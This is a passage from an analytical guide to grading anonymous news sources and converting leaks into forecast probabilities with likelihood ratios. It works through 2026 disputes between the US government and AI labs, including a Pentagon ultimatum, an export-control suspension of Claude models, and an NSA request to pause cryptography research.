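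Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, argue that such scales hide subjective judgement instead of guiding it. They propose replacing the scales with flexible guidelines, under which evaluators would state a numerical probability that the information is accurate, work with the people who collected it, and re-evaluate it as new information comes in. Mandel also co-authored both recent experiments, so the critique and much of the newer evidence come from one research group. But Samet had reached a similar recommendation more than 40 years earlier using different people and methods.

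The letters and numbers still work as a checklist for forecasters, because using them means judging the source separately from whether the claim fits what else is known. They are a poor way to communicate the result, so someone who writes "B3" in a private log should also write down the probability they mean by it.

### The US sourcing directives

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, relies on written descriptions of sources. The two main rules, Intelligence Community Directives 203 and 206, were both signed in January 2015, and neither requires a letter or number grade.

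ODNI's Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine standards for written analysis. The first requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, and another requires them to separate the information they received from their own assumptions and judgements. In the Axios story about Boeing and Lockheed Martin, for example, the calls to the contractors were information, while the idea that the military was leaning towards a designation was a judgement.

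Under Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts describe a source in a short "source descriptor", which can cover the source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and the chance that someone is deliberately deceiving them. They should also describe the source when the information is much older than the report that contains it.

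Readers of news coverage can easily overlook how old the information is. Bloomberg's report of 5 March that Amodei had resumed talks, for example, may have been a day out of date. In a fast negotiation, a forecaster should note both when the story appeared and when the source last knew the state of the talks.

Directive 206 also tells analysts to cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. Anyone who cited the court docket would have avoided The Next Web's mistake about the April appeals ruling.

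For complex products, ODNI strongly encourages a "source summary statement", which covers the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together. A forecaster could have written one on the evening of 24 February, after the meeting between Hegseth and Amodei:

*Two news stories rely on at least two unnamed people, at least one of them at the Pentagon. Both stories give the Friday deadline and both threatened penalties. The accounts differ only on the tone of the meeting. On the record, Anthropic has described only good-faith conversations. The "cordial" source in each story may be the same person.*

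That takes a few minutes to write, and it makes it easy to see that the deadline was much better supported than any claim about the mood.

Directive 206 requires agencies to keep a record for at least a year of sources that may change or disappear, such as web pages. Forecasters should save stories too, because news sites revise them after publication. The rules for open material are still developing, and the Federation of American Scientists lists a separate December 2024 standard on citing publicly available information.

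### Grading a news story

An intelligence officer usually knows who an informant is, but a newspaper reader has to grade the reporter's judgement of an anonymous source. So the letter grade has to describe the outlet, the reporter and whatever the attribution reveals about the source, while the number grade still describes the claim.

A source's access varies from claim to claim. A senior Pentagon official may know exactly what Hegseth intends but have only a third-hand account of what an Anthropic executive said to a supplier. A story can attribute both claims to the same official, so each claim needs its own grade.

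"Three people familiar with the talks" are better than one, but if the same negotiator briefed all three, they add little to the negotiator's own account. The Admiralty Code rates a claim 1 only if an independent source confirms it. In a dispute between a government and a lab, the best confirmation comes from the opposing side or from an outsider such as a contractor.

The Associated Press's published rules let reporters use an unnamed source only if the information is vital to the story and unavailable on the record, and the source is reliable and in a position to know. A manager must know who the source is and approve the use. The agency normally requires more than one unnamed source, but in rare cases it accepts a single authoritative person whose account is so detailed that it leaves no doubt about its accuracy.

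The agency's story of 24 February attributed its account of the meeting to one person familiar with it. If the reporters followed these rules, either that person was authoritative and gave a detailed account, or the newsroom had further support that it didn't describe. This justifies a better letter than the attribution alone would. But the agency's rules also bar opinion from unnamed sources, and the same story printed the source's view that the meeting was "cordial", so the rules don't filter out everything they appear to forbid.

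Precise details make a report's core claim more credible because they make an invented story easier to expose. A source who makes up a Friday deadline and two penalties will be found out within days. But details also make a story more persuasive than it should be, since each one can be wrong. If a story makes three independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or about 51%.

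"A letter seen by Bloomberg" is stronger evidence than "a letter described to Bloomberg", because in the second case a source chose which parts to describe. Once Bloomberg's reporters had seen the Pentagon's written determination, there was no reasonable doubt that the designation existed. A draft contract is weaker evidence of an outcome, even when a reporter has read all of it, because it shows what one side proposed and the other side may have already rejected it.

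The most useful record of a source's accuracy covers only similar claims, since an outlet can be excellent on personnel news and poor on negotiations. In the Pentagon dispute, four of the five reported threats of action held up fully. Laplace's correction, which adds one success and one failure, turns that into 5/7, or 71%. This is a reasonable provisional estimate for the next threat Axios reports from the same officials, but a poor one for a different administration or a report that a deal is near.

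The credibility number can lead forecasters to count their starting estimate twice. Samet describes it as the probability that the reported fact is true in the light of all other available information. A forecaster who thinks a designation is likely might grade a report of one as "probably true" for that reason, then raise the estimate because of the grade. To avoid this, the forecaster should base the grade on the report's own support, such as documents and independent confirmation, and account for the claim's general plausibility only in the starting estimate.

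### How often merger rumours come true

The most useful measurements of accuracy come from mergers, because a takeover bid is a public event with a date. Ahern and Sosyura (2015), in *Rumor Has It*, collected about 500 merger rumours that the press published between 2000 and 2011. About 33% came true, meaning the target received a public bid within a year.

The study also found that reporters with more experience, specialised education and expertise in the industry were right more often. Stories about famous companies that interest a broad readership were right less often, presumably because they attract readers even when the evidence is thin. Investors did not take full account of these differences. The target's share price typically jumped on the day of the rumour and then lost part of the gain.

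*Clearly Heard on the Street* (Pound and Zeckhauser, 1990), an older study of takeover rumours in a Wall Street Journal column, had similar results. Few of the rumours were soon followed by a bid, and share prices had already risen substantially in the month before publication. On average, an investor could not make an unusual profit by buying or selling when the column appeared, so the market seems to have priced the rumours about right.

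A kind of report can be wrong most of the time and still be strong evidence. Most companies receive no takeover bid in a given year. If 4% did, and 33% of rumoured targets did, a rumoured target would be about eight times as likely to receive a bid as a similar company.

The 33% also doesn't measure how honest or careful the reporting was. Suppose that 55 of 100 rumours describe real talks, that 30 of those talks lead to a bid, and that 3 of the other 45 companies receive a bid anyway. The success rate is 33%, although reporters were right about the talks 55% of the time. The rate would also be 33% if only 35 rumours described real talks and the numbers of bids were the same. We can't tell from the published rate which case is closer to the truth.

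How often reports prove right also depends on how long you wait. If bids arrived at a constant monthly rate, 33% within a year would mean about 3.3% a month, or under 10% within three months. Rumoured bids probably come faster than that at first, but the figure for an event due within weeks should still be lower than the annual one. Some negotiations take much longer than a year, and a one-year limit would have counted even the official announcement of the Canada–EU trade deal as false.

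Good figures on how often leaks prove right seem to be lacking for the areas closest to government–lab conflicts. Castle and Pelc recorded which trade documents leaked and who probably leaked them, but not how often leaked claims about trade talks came true. Leaked appointments and regulatory decisions would be good subjects for a similar count, since both end in a public announcement. For now, a forecaster has the merger figures and small records from individual disputes.

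### Why the merger rate transfers imperfectly

A merger needs two companies to agree, and often regulators too. A deal between a lab and a government department is similar, so a sensible first guess is that about a third of reports that such a deal is coming within a year will prove right. That is a bad guess for threats, because one side can carry them out alone.

A report can also be accurate when published and still be followed by a different outcome. Suppose the threat of designation had led Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" on 26 February. Hegseth would have had no reason to designate the company, and anyone scoring the Axios report of 16 February by the outcome would have marked it wrong, even though he had been as close to a designation on the 16th as the official said.

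In the real dispute, reports that Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act were accurate, and reports that a deal had been close were well supported, but he did not use the act and the two sides did not reach a deal.

Publication can also change the outcome. A merger rumour pushes up the target's share price, which can make the purchase too expensive. Leaking a concession can similarly damage a deal with a lab. How often reported events happen therefore depends on both the accuracy of the reporting and the effects of publishing it.

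A forecaster should record both whether a report's claim was true when the story appeared and whether the event it pointed to happened. The first measures the reliability of the reporter and the source, and the second measures how often such situations lead to the event. A forecaster who records only the second will mark down reporters who accurately described negotiations that later collapsed.

The finding about famous companies probably does apply to AI labs. Anthropic and OpenAI attract readers far beyond the technology press, so editors have a reason to run thin stories about them. A specialist defence publication's report on a minor procurement disagreement may be more reliable, since few people would click on it unless they needed the information.

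### Grading two reports from February 2026

Axios's reports of 15 and 16 February are useful for practising grading because each contains claims of quite different quality. Knowing what happened next makes it easy to favour the claims that held up, so the grades here use only what the stories and the law contained at the time.

| Report | Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Feb | The Pentagon is considering ending its relationship with Anthropic | B2 | A senior official was openly making the threat |
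| 15 Feb | An Anthropic executive asked Palantir about Claude's role in the Maduro raid | C3 | Specific, but second-hand at best |
| 15 Feb | The question implied disapproval | C6 | One side's reading of another person's meaning |
| 16 Feb | Hegseth is "close" to designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk | B3 | Good access, no independent confirmation |
| 16 Feb | A designation would force all military contractors to drop Anthropic | C4 | The designation law is much narrower |

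A strict user of the Admiralty Code would grade every source in the table F, since no reader knew who the officials were or whether they had been right before. The table's B grades rate the channel, a national outlet quoting senior officials at some length about their own side's plans, though a more cautious grader could reasonably choose C. The table gives a C where the officials were describing things outside their direct knowledge.

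The claim that the Pentagon was "considering" a break gets a 2 because it is modest. When a senior official tells a reporter that everything is on the table, at least that official is considering a break. The claim that Hegseth was "close" to a designation is much stronger. The Pentagon's spokesman had said on the record that the department was reviewing the relationship, which is consistent with that claim, but a review is a much smaller step than a designation.

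The claim about Hegseth stays at 3 rather than rising to 2, even though two stories on consecutive days described similar threats. The sources were "a senior administration official" and "a senior Pentagon official", who may have been the same person, since a Pentagon official is also an administration official. Even if they were two people, they would have been repeating one department's position.

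The claim about contractors should be graded in two parts, as a prediction of what Hegseth would order and as a statement of what the law allowed. The prediction deserved about the same grade as the rest of the threat. The legal statement went well beyond the text of section 3252, which a reader could have checked that day. A company deciding whether to stop using Claude would have needed to assess both parts.

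The claim that Anthropic put a question to Palantir stays at 3, because Anthropic's denial made an exception for routine technical matters and someone at Anthropic could have regarded the question as routine. The claim that the question showed disapproval gets a 6, because Axios reported an official's interpretation of the question and readers had nothing to compare it with.

Samet's captains gave B3 an average probability of 67%, which is plausible for the claim that Hegseth was close to designating Anthropic. The probability that he would do so by the end of the month also depends on the starting estimate and on whether Anthropic would give in.

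Nine days later the grades needed revising, as Irwin and Mandel recommend. By the evening of 25 February, two newsrooms had reported Hegseth's ultimatum and Lockheed had confirmed the Pentagon's questions. Lockheed was outside the negotiation and spoke on the record, so the claim that the Pentagon was seriously preparing a designation now deserved a 1. Hegseth also repeated the complaint about the raid, but this changed neither grade for that story because he was probably relying on the same account as the official who had spoken to Axios.

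## Turning a report into a change in probability

A grade of B3 describes how well supported a claim is, but a forecaster can't tell from the grade whether a report that a settlement is near should raise their estimate from 25% to 30% or to 80%. The size of the increase depends on how many times more likely the report would be if a settlement were coming than if it weren't. Bayes' rule combines that ratio with the original estimate to give the new one.

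### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 25% is 0.25/0.75, or odds of 1/3. The likelihood ratio of a report is how many times more probable the report is if the outcome will happen than if it will not. To update, the forecaster multiplies:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

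With a ratio of 4, odds of 1/3 become 4/3. Dividing 4/3 by 1 + 4/3 converts them back into a probability, 57%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose that 100 of 400 disputes will settle by the deadline, and that a story about an imminent settlement appears in 60% of those 100 and 15% of the other 300, a ratio of 4. Then 60 stories are about disputes that will settle and 45 are about disputes that won't, so 57% of the 105 stories come before a settlement.

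The same likelihood ratio changes some estimates proportionally much more than others. A ratio of 4 raises 2% to 8%, but raises 90% only to 97%. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 lowers the estimate.

The likelihood ratio compares how likely a story would be if the outcome it points to were coming with how likely it would be if that outcome were not. Readers tend to consider only the first probability, and the second is usually harder to judge.

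### From the source's words to the outcome

A report that a deal is close can mislead. The source may not know how the talks stand, or may not be honest about it. Even if the report is accurate, the talks may not produce a deal before the deadline.

David Schum, an American scholar of evidence, divided a witness's credibility into honesty, objectivity and quality of observation. This helps with leaks because an honest official who attended a meeting can still report what they hoped to hear. But for a rough calculation, one number can cover all three.

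Let r be the chance that the source knows how the talks stand and reports it truthfully. Otherwise the source is guessing or bluffing, and says "close" with probability q whatever the true position. If the talks really are close, the chance of a "close" report is r + (1 − r)q. If they aren't, a sound source would not say so, and the chance is only (1 − r)q. The likelihood ratio is therefore

(r + (1 − r)q) / ((1 − r)q)

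With r = 0.6 and q = 0.3, the numerator is 0.72 and the denominator is 0.12, so the ratio is 6. If the source bluffs more because their side gains from optimism, raising q to 0.6, the ratio falls to 3.5. A source who would say "close" whatever happened has r = 0 and q = 1, so the ratio is 1.

In philosophy of science, *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) uses the same approach to work out how far results from less than fully reliable instruments support a hypothesis. Applying the formula to leaks requires strong assumptions: a sound source is never mistaken and is equally willing to talk whether the news is good or bad, an unsound source's words are unrelated to the truth, and the reporter accurately passes on what the source says. If a side calls talks "close" mainly when they are failing, its reports are evidence against a deal, but the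 formula cannot count them that way.

The ratio of 6 applies to whether the talks are close to agreement, but the forecaster wants the probability that the dispute will end by the deadline. Suppose that 80% of the disputes that end by the deadline are close to agreement at this point and the other 20% settle suddenly, while 5% of those that don't end by then are close. The chance of a "close" report is then 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.60 if the dispute will end in time, and 0.05 × 0.72 + 0.95 × 0.12 = 0.15 if it won't. The ratio for the outcome is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4.

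That ratio is much lower when someone outside the talks still has to agree. If 30% of the disputes that missed the deadline had also been close to a deal, instead of 5%, the ratio would be 2. Michael accurately reported in his email of 4 March that the two sides were close, but there was no deal because Hegseth had not agreed.

On the original figures, even a forecaster who knew for certain that the talks were close would have a likelihood ratio of 80/5, or 16. That raises a starting probability of 25% to 84%, and more leaks about the state of the talks can't justify going higher.

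### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two models built on one underlying system on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Two days later, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials about a way to get past the safeguards, and at least five other companies raised concerns.

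On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter extended export controls to AI models and to access to them. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

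The two sides gave different reasons for the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called it a "misunderstanding" about a narrow bypass that exposed minor, previously known software flaws. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The difference mattered for forecasting how long the ban would last, because Anthropic could fix a bypass within weeks, but a general concern about foreign military intelligence has no obvious technical fix.

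On Friday 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Lutnick wrote in a letter that joint work on the risks of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

The leak came the next day, when Axios reported, citing "a source close to the situation", that the administration was close to letting Fable 5 return and that insiders expected this could happen as soon as the coming week. A second source said that talks would continue over the weekend and that Anthropic expected to restore access soon. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet approved the model, though other agencies had, and Axios called the outcome "unpredictable".

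Before the leak, a forecaster who took Friday's letter into account might reasonably have given a 25% chance that Commerce would lift the Fable 5 restrictions by the end of Saturday 4 July. FutureSearch's June forecast had a median return date of 9 July, which also implied a chance below half. The figures above give the leak a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises 25% to 57%.

The missing approvals were the main reason for a lower ratio. The Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court, and the National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so one objection could have held up both approvals. Two facts supported a higher ratio. The source would have looked foolish within days if the claim was wrong, and Friday's letter showed that Commerce was already relaxing its position.

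Commerce lifted the controls three days after the leak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the settlement to a new filter, which the company says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and to commitments such as giving the government earlier access to new models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic "to ensure alignment across the US Government". This suggests that he did seek the other agencies' agreement.

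The Commerce Department may not have needed the Pentagon's approval to lift the controls. In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the department had imposed them without an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Lifting controls may work differently, but if Commerce could also do that alone, the Pentagon's missing approval was a smaller obstacle than the leak implied. A forecaster who looked up who had the legal power to lift the controls could have justified a higher ratio on 27 June.

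### A second report from the same source

Suppose another newspaper had then run a story with the same claim from another unnamed person. A forecaster who treated it as new evidence would multiply the odds by 4 again, from 4/3 to 16/3, raising the probability to 84%, a figure that only certainty about the state of the talks could justify.

If the same person had spoken to both newspapers, the second story would add very little. It would make it less likely that the first reporter had misunderstood the source and show that another newsroom found the source worth quoting. A ratio of 1.2 is fair for that, so the odds become 4/3 × 1.2 = 1.6 and the probability becomes 62%.

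Even two independent sources would not justify 84%. Both would be describing the state of the talks, and neither could tell us what the Pentagon would do next. On the same figures, the chance that both say "close" is 0.8 × 0.72² + 0.2 × 0.12² = 0.418 if the dispute will end in time, and 0.05 × 0.72² + 0.95 × 0.12² = 0.040 if it won't. The combined ratio is about 10.5, well below 16, which gives a probability of 78%.

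A forecaster who can't tell whether two stories came from the same person should choose a probability between 62% and 78%, closer to 62%. Two stories from one person would almost certainly agree, while stories from two people might not, so the agreement makes a single source more likely.

Different people can also be wrong for the same reason. François Claveau, discussing Bovens and Hartmann's theory, explains that evidence is more varied when its pieces share fewer possible reasons for being unreliable. Two Anthropic employees who want the model back and heard about the talks from the same negotiator are not much more than one source. An Anthropic employee and a Commerce official are much closer to independent, although the two sides may have told each other the same optimistic story.

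When witnesses are independent, an odd claim can end up more believable than an ordinary one. Bovens and Hartmann's *Testimony* (2003) calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. A bluffer is unlikely to hit on a particular odd detail, so q is small for odd claims. Suppose r is 0.6 for both claims, the ordinary claim starts at 50% with q = 0.3, and the odd one starts at 5% with q = 0.02. After one witness, the ordinary claim rises to 86% and the odd one to 80%. After a second, they rise to 97% and 99.7%.

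According to reports of the 24 February meeting, Hegseth threatened both to shut Anthropic out and to force it to supply the Pentagon, which seem like opposites. Two newsrooms reported both threats on the same day, which was strong evidence that he had made them, unless one person had briefed both newsrooms. Even then, that person had probably heard the threats, because few people would invent that combination.

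### Stories that repeat other stories

Circular reporting happens when several outlets repeat one account and the repetition looks like confirmation. For example, a day after the 27 June leak, The Jerusalem Post's *Following two-week US government ban, Anthropic’s Fable 5 to come back online* reported the Axios story under its own headline. It credited Axios but changed the "source close to the situation" to "a source from Anthropic", and it said concerns "were resolved" where Axios had reported that officials were close to lifting a restriction. It also left out the two agencies that had yet to agree.

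A reader of both stories might have counted two sources, one close to the talks and one inside Anthropic. They might also have set the probability too high because the later version left out the main caveat. Or they might have discounted the claim as company spin, although Axios had not said which side its source was on.

The News International's *Trump Administration likely to unblock Anthropic Fable 5 soon* (2026) also appeared on 27 June and attributed the expected return to "industry experts". They may have been relying on Axios or on their own reading of Friday's letter. In either case they were not in the talks, so the story's likelihood ratio should be close to 1.

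The letter is easy to count twice because Axios quoted it in the 27 June story alongside new claims from unnamed sources. A forecaster who had raised their estimate on Friday because of the letter should have updated on Saturday only for the new claims.

Some outlets name the source of a claim. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) credited its account of Amazon's role to Anthropic's blog post, so readers could see it was Anthropic's version. When an outlet names no source, a distinctive phrase or repeated mistake often shows where the story came from. The simplest way to avoid counting a source twice is to log each claim under its earliest known source and update once for each source, however many headlines follow.

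### Experiments on repeated claims

People find this hard even when they can see the repetition. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants to estimate a hidden number from four computer-generated clues. One group saw the clues separately. For the other group, three intermediaries each averaged their own clue with the same fourth clue and passed on the result, so the fourth clue influenced everything these participants read. They knew how the clues were combined and could undo the averaging with simple arithmetic.

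Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for allowing fully for the overlap, to 1, for ignoring it. The median was 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the other group. In one round, the best estimate was 4,810, but taking every report at face value gave 3,209. Tripling the payments barely changed the scores, and the error was just as large in a version with a market. But in a simpler version of the task the median fell to 0, and drawing participants' attention to the overlap and the underlying clues greatly improved their estimates. Most could do the sums but hadn't approached the problem that way.

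In *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), 240 people read invented articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read one article for and one against. A second group read four for and one against, and each of the four cited a different expert. A third group read the same mix, but the four articles all cited the same expert. Compared with the first group, confidence in the positive view was 15 points out of 100 higher in the second group and 13 points higher in the third. The participants had noticed who the articles cited, and most could name the experts afterwards.

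The readers may have had a sensible reason, since four journalists who choose the same expert may have judged that expert to be the best. So the researchers repeated the test with invented student essays, whose writers could not have checked the claims, and the results were almost the same. In another version, they first asked participants whether agreement between separate sources was more believable than agreement based on a single source. Half said it was, but even their ratings did not differ significantly between the two.

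The exception was a story about a bear on a school campus. Four students who each said they had seen it raised confidence by 23 points, but one student quoted four times raised it by only 4. People seem to discount repetition better when a claim depends on someone having seen something. Forecasters can use this by rephrasing a leak as an observation. For example, "officials expect a deal" sounds like a widely shared view, but "someone read the draft on Friday" makes a forecaster ask who read it and whether the other stories come from the same person.

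The later study *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* used 60 real claims in a mock social media feed. Most of its 78 participants did not find a consensus more persuasive when it was independent, though some did. They were ordinary adults recruited online, and practiced forecasters may do better. But a forecaster following a fast-moving dispute reads dozens of overlapping stories under time pressure, which is closer to the conditions in which Enke and Zimmermann's participants did worst.

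### Denials and silence

A denial is evidence against a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were true. Suppose that a department denies 90% of false stories about its talks and 80% of true ones. Its denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, and lowers an estimate of 57% to 54%. If the department does not deny the story, the ratio is 0.2/0.1, or 2, and the estimate rises to 73%. When a department denies almost every story, the absence of a denial is more informative than a denial.

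Estimating a statement's likelihood ratio requires some idea of the speaker's habits. Amazon responded to the report that it had alerted the White House by saying that governments often seek its counsel on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. It would probably have said this whether or not the report was true, so the ratio was about 1. Anthropic's post of 30 June confirmed that a report by Amazon researchers had led to the order. Anthropic's statement on 12 June that it was working to restore access was as uninformative as Amazon's reply, since no company in its position would say otherwise.

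A specific denial from a named person counts for more. Michael could have declined to comment on 5 March, but he posted that there was no active negotiation. He would have looked foolish if an agreement had followed two days later. His post was therefore decent evidence that no deal was imminent, even though he had reason to make Anthropic look isolated.

The same rule applies when no report appears. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some outlet will report progress this week if a settlement is coming, and a 10% chance if it isn't. A week with no such report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and lowers an estimate of 25% to 16%. For a contract dispute that hardly any reporter is following, the chances might be 5% and 1%, and a quiet week would lower the same estimate only to 24%. So the forecaster has to ask who would have heard about progress and whether they would have published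 it.

People often fail to account for information they haven't seen. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the numbers on the side they had guessed, and few or none of the others.

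Suppose a participant first sees 130, guesses "above", and then sees 110, 130 and 150. The visible average is 130. But two numbers are missing, and they must be below 100, so each is 70 on average. The best estimate is (520 + 140)/6, or 110. Many participants gave the visible average, and Enke's evidence suggests that they didn't think of the missing numbers at all. The error was more common when the arithmetic was harder. A short reminder on the screen about the unseen numbers cut the error by about half.

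News about negotiations is filtered in a similar way. Days on which nothing changed rarely make headlines, so most reports during an active dispute describe a threat, a breakthrough or a collapse. A forecaster can keep a log that includes the days without news, which works like Enke's reminder.

Selection also happens within a single story. Suppose a reporter calls three independent sources and runs a "close" story if any of them says so. With r = 0.6 and q = 0.3, at least one will say "close" 98% of the time if the talks are close and 32% of the time if they aren't, so the ratio for the state of the talks falls from 6 to about 3. Good reporters also print what the doubtful sources told them. The 27 June story's warning about the two agencies made its main claim more credible, because it suggested that Axios was not just passing on good news.

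### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Forensic scientists use likelihood ratios to express the strength of evidence. *Reservations about likelihood ratios (and some other aspects of forensic 'Bayesianism')* (Risinger, 2013) criticises this practice, concentrating on how little "subjective" probabilities can accomplish. The objection is stronger for leaks than for laboratory evidence, because a laboratory can sometimes measure how often a test gives a false match, but nobody has measured how often Pentagon officials say "close" when talks are failing. The 0.6, 0.3, 80% and 5% used here are judgements, so a single output of 57% looks more exact than it is.

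The best response is to show how much the answer changes with the inputs. For the 27 June leak, a sceptic might set r at 0.4 and q at 0.5, and an optimist might choose 0.8 and 0.2. With the 80% and 5% unchanged, the ratio for the outcome is 1.9 for the sceptic and 8.5 for the optimist. The table gives the resulting probabilities for ratios in roughly that range and three starting estimates.

| Starting estimate | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 8 |
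|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 26% | 41% | 59% |
| 25% | 40% | 57% | 73% |
| 35% | 52% | 68% | 81% |

Anyone who had to act on the forecast should know that the range is wide. But every cell is higher than its starting estimate, so ignoring the leak was a mistake under any of these assumptions. Treating the return of Fable 5 as settled was also a mistake, because no cell reaches 85%.

Someone who changes their forecast without writing down a ratio is still guessing at one. Moving from 25% to 90% after reading the story multiplies the odds by 27. On the figures used here, even knowing for certain about the talks would justify a smaller increase. Calculating the implied ratio is therefore a quick way to catch an overreaction. The merger rumours provide a rough outside comparison, since a rise from 4% to 33% is a ratio of about 12. But a story about talks with a government that has two approvals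 outstanding should probably get a lower ratio than that.

Varying one input at a time also shows which fact is most worth checking. The 57% probability rises to 70% if r is raised from 0.6 to 0.8, and falls to 45% if r is lowered to 0.4. It falls to 40% if the share of failed cases that had also been close is raised from 5% to 30%. On 27 June a reader was unlikely to identify Axios's source, but could find out from the export rules whether the Pentagon could block Commerce's decision.

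## Reconciling accounts that contradict each other

Many contradictions between reports disappear once a forecaster checks what each one describes. The forecaster should ask whether the accounts concern the same event, date and people, whether they use words such as "pause" or "deal" in the same sense, and whether both could be true. These checks should come before deciding which report is wrong or ignoring the one from the less trustworthy outlet.

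A dispute over encryption in late 2026 tests each of these checks. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secure. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, had asked both labs to pause such research. Reports over the next three days seemed to disagree about whether the labs had done so.

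### Do the accounts describe the same thing?

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. The papers set out a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Five days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement that their findings "do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards" (NIST is the US standards agency). The statement was about separate, unpublished findings, which the labs wrote had nothing to do with the papers. A reader who thought both texts were about the same discovery would have concluded that Anthropic had contradicted itself within a week.

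The reports appear to conflict on when the NSA made its request. According to Faisal, the Times placed it "in recent weeks". Reuters reported on 6 December that Anthropic had been on hold since October, and one source said it had lost nearly two months (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Perhaps the NSA approached Anthropic before OpenAI, or "recent weeks" was imprecise. Anthropic could also have stopped before the NSA asked, in which case the request did not cause the pause.

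Dates also change as newsrooms rewrite each other's stories. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, dated Anthropic's halt to October, then wrote in the next sentence that the order to stop "came last week".

The reports differ on which labs were involved. The Times named two labs, and Reuters named those two and Google. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote for Axios that the Trump administration had asked "the labs". The claim that "all the labs paused" could therefore be true if it covers only the two labs in the Times but false if it includes Google. It would also be false if the NSA had asked a fourth lab, which no reporter has named, and that lab didn't pause.

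Accounts can seem to contradict each other because of their wording. According to Faisal's summary of the Times story, the NSA asked the labs to halt the work and confine any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency. A lab that did this could truthfully say it had paused or that it had continued under restrictions. Wheatley called the request an "order", which suggests legal force, but Reuters could not establish whether even the NSA's proposed new rules would be formal requirements.

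Faisal and Reuters summarized the Times story differently. Faisal read it as reporting a request and wrote that nobody knew whether the labs had complied. Reuters wrote that the Times had reported that the labs paused at the NSA's request. Anyone working from summaries is safest counting only what they share, which here is the request.

### Could both be true?

On 2 December the NSA called the labs' discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). They are compatible, because a weakness can be serious for secrets that must stay safe for decades even if nobody can exploit it yet. The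 joint statement ruled out only a threat that was both immediate and widespread. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the "seemingly mixed messages" left even security experts struggling to judge how bad things were.

Accounts also seemed to conflict over whether RSA-2048, the standard that protects much online banking, had been broken. When someone on X asked, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, replied, "There are things worse than that," and then deleted the post. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the findings had not compromised RSA-2048 (bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026)). Prince never said that RSA-2048 was broken, though his reply sounds like a yes. A British official said on the record that the research concerned other algorithms in current use,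 which fits both the Financial Times report and Prince's reply.

VandeHei's "It's unclear if all did" is also compatible with the Reuters report that three labs had paused, because VandeHei was describing what Axios knew and Reuters may have found out more. Michael's email in March was also compatible with his denial the next day.

With enough ingenuity, a forecaster can reconcile almost any two accounts, so they should estimate how likely the reconciling story is. If two accounts can both be true only if an official misdated a meeting and a reporter misunderstood a job title, and these are independent errors with a 20% chance each, the story has a 4% chance. If there is a 30% chance that one of the two sources is wrong, that is the better explanation. The reconciliation of the two statements of 2 December is more plausible because it needs only the ordinary meanings of "significant" and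 "immediate".

### Five sources against two

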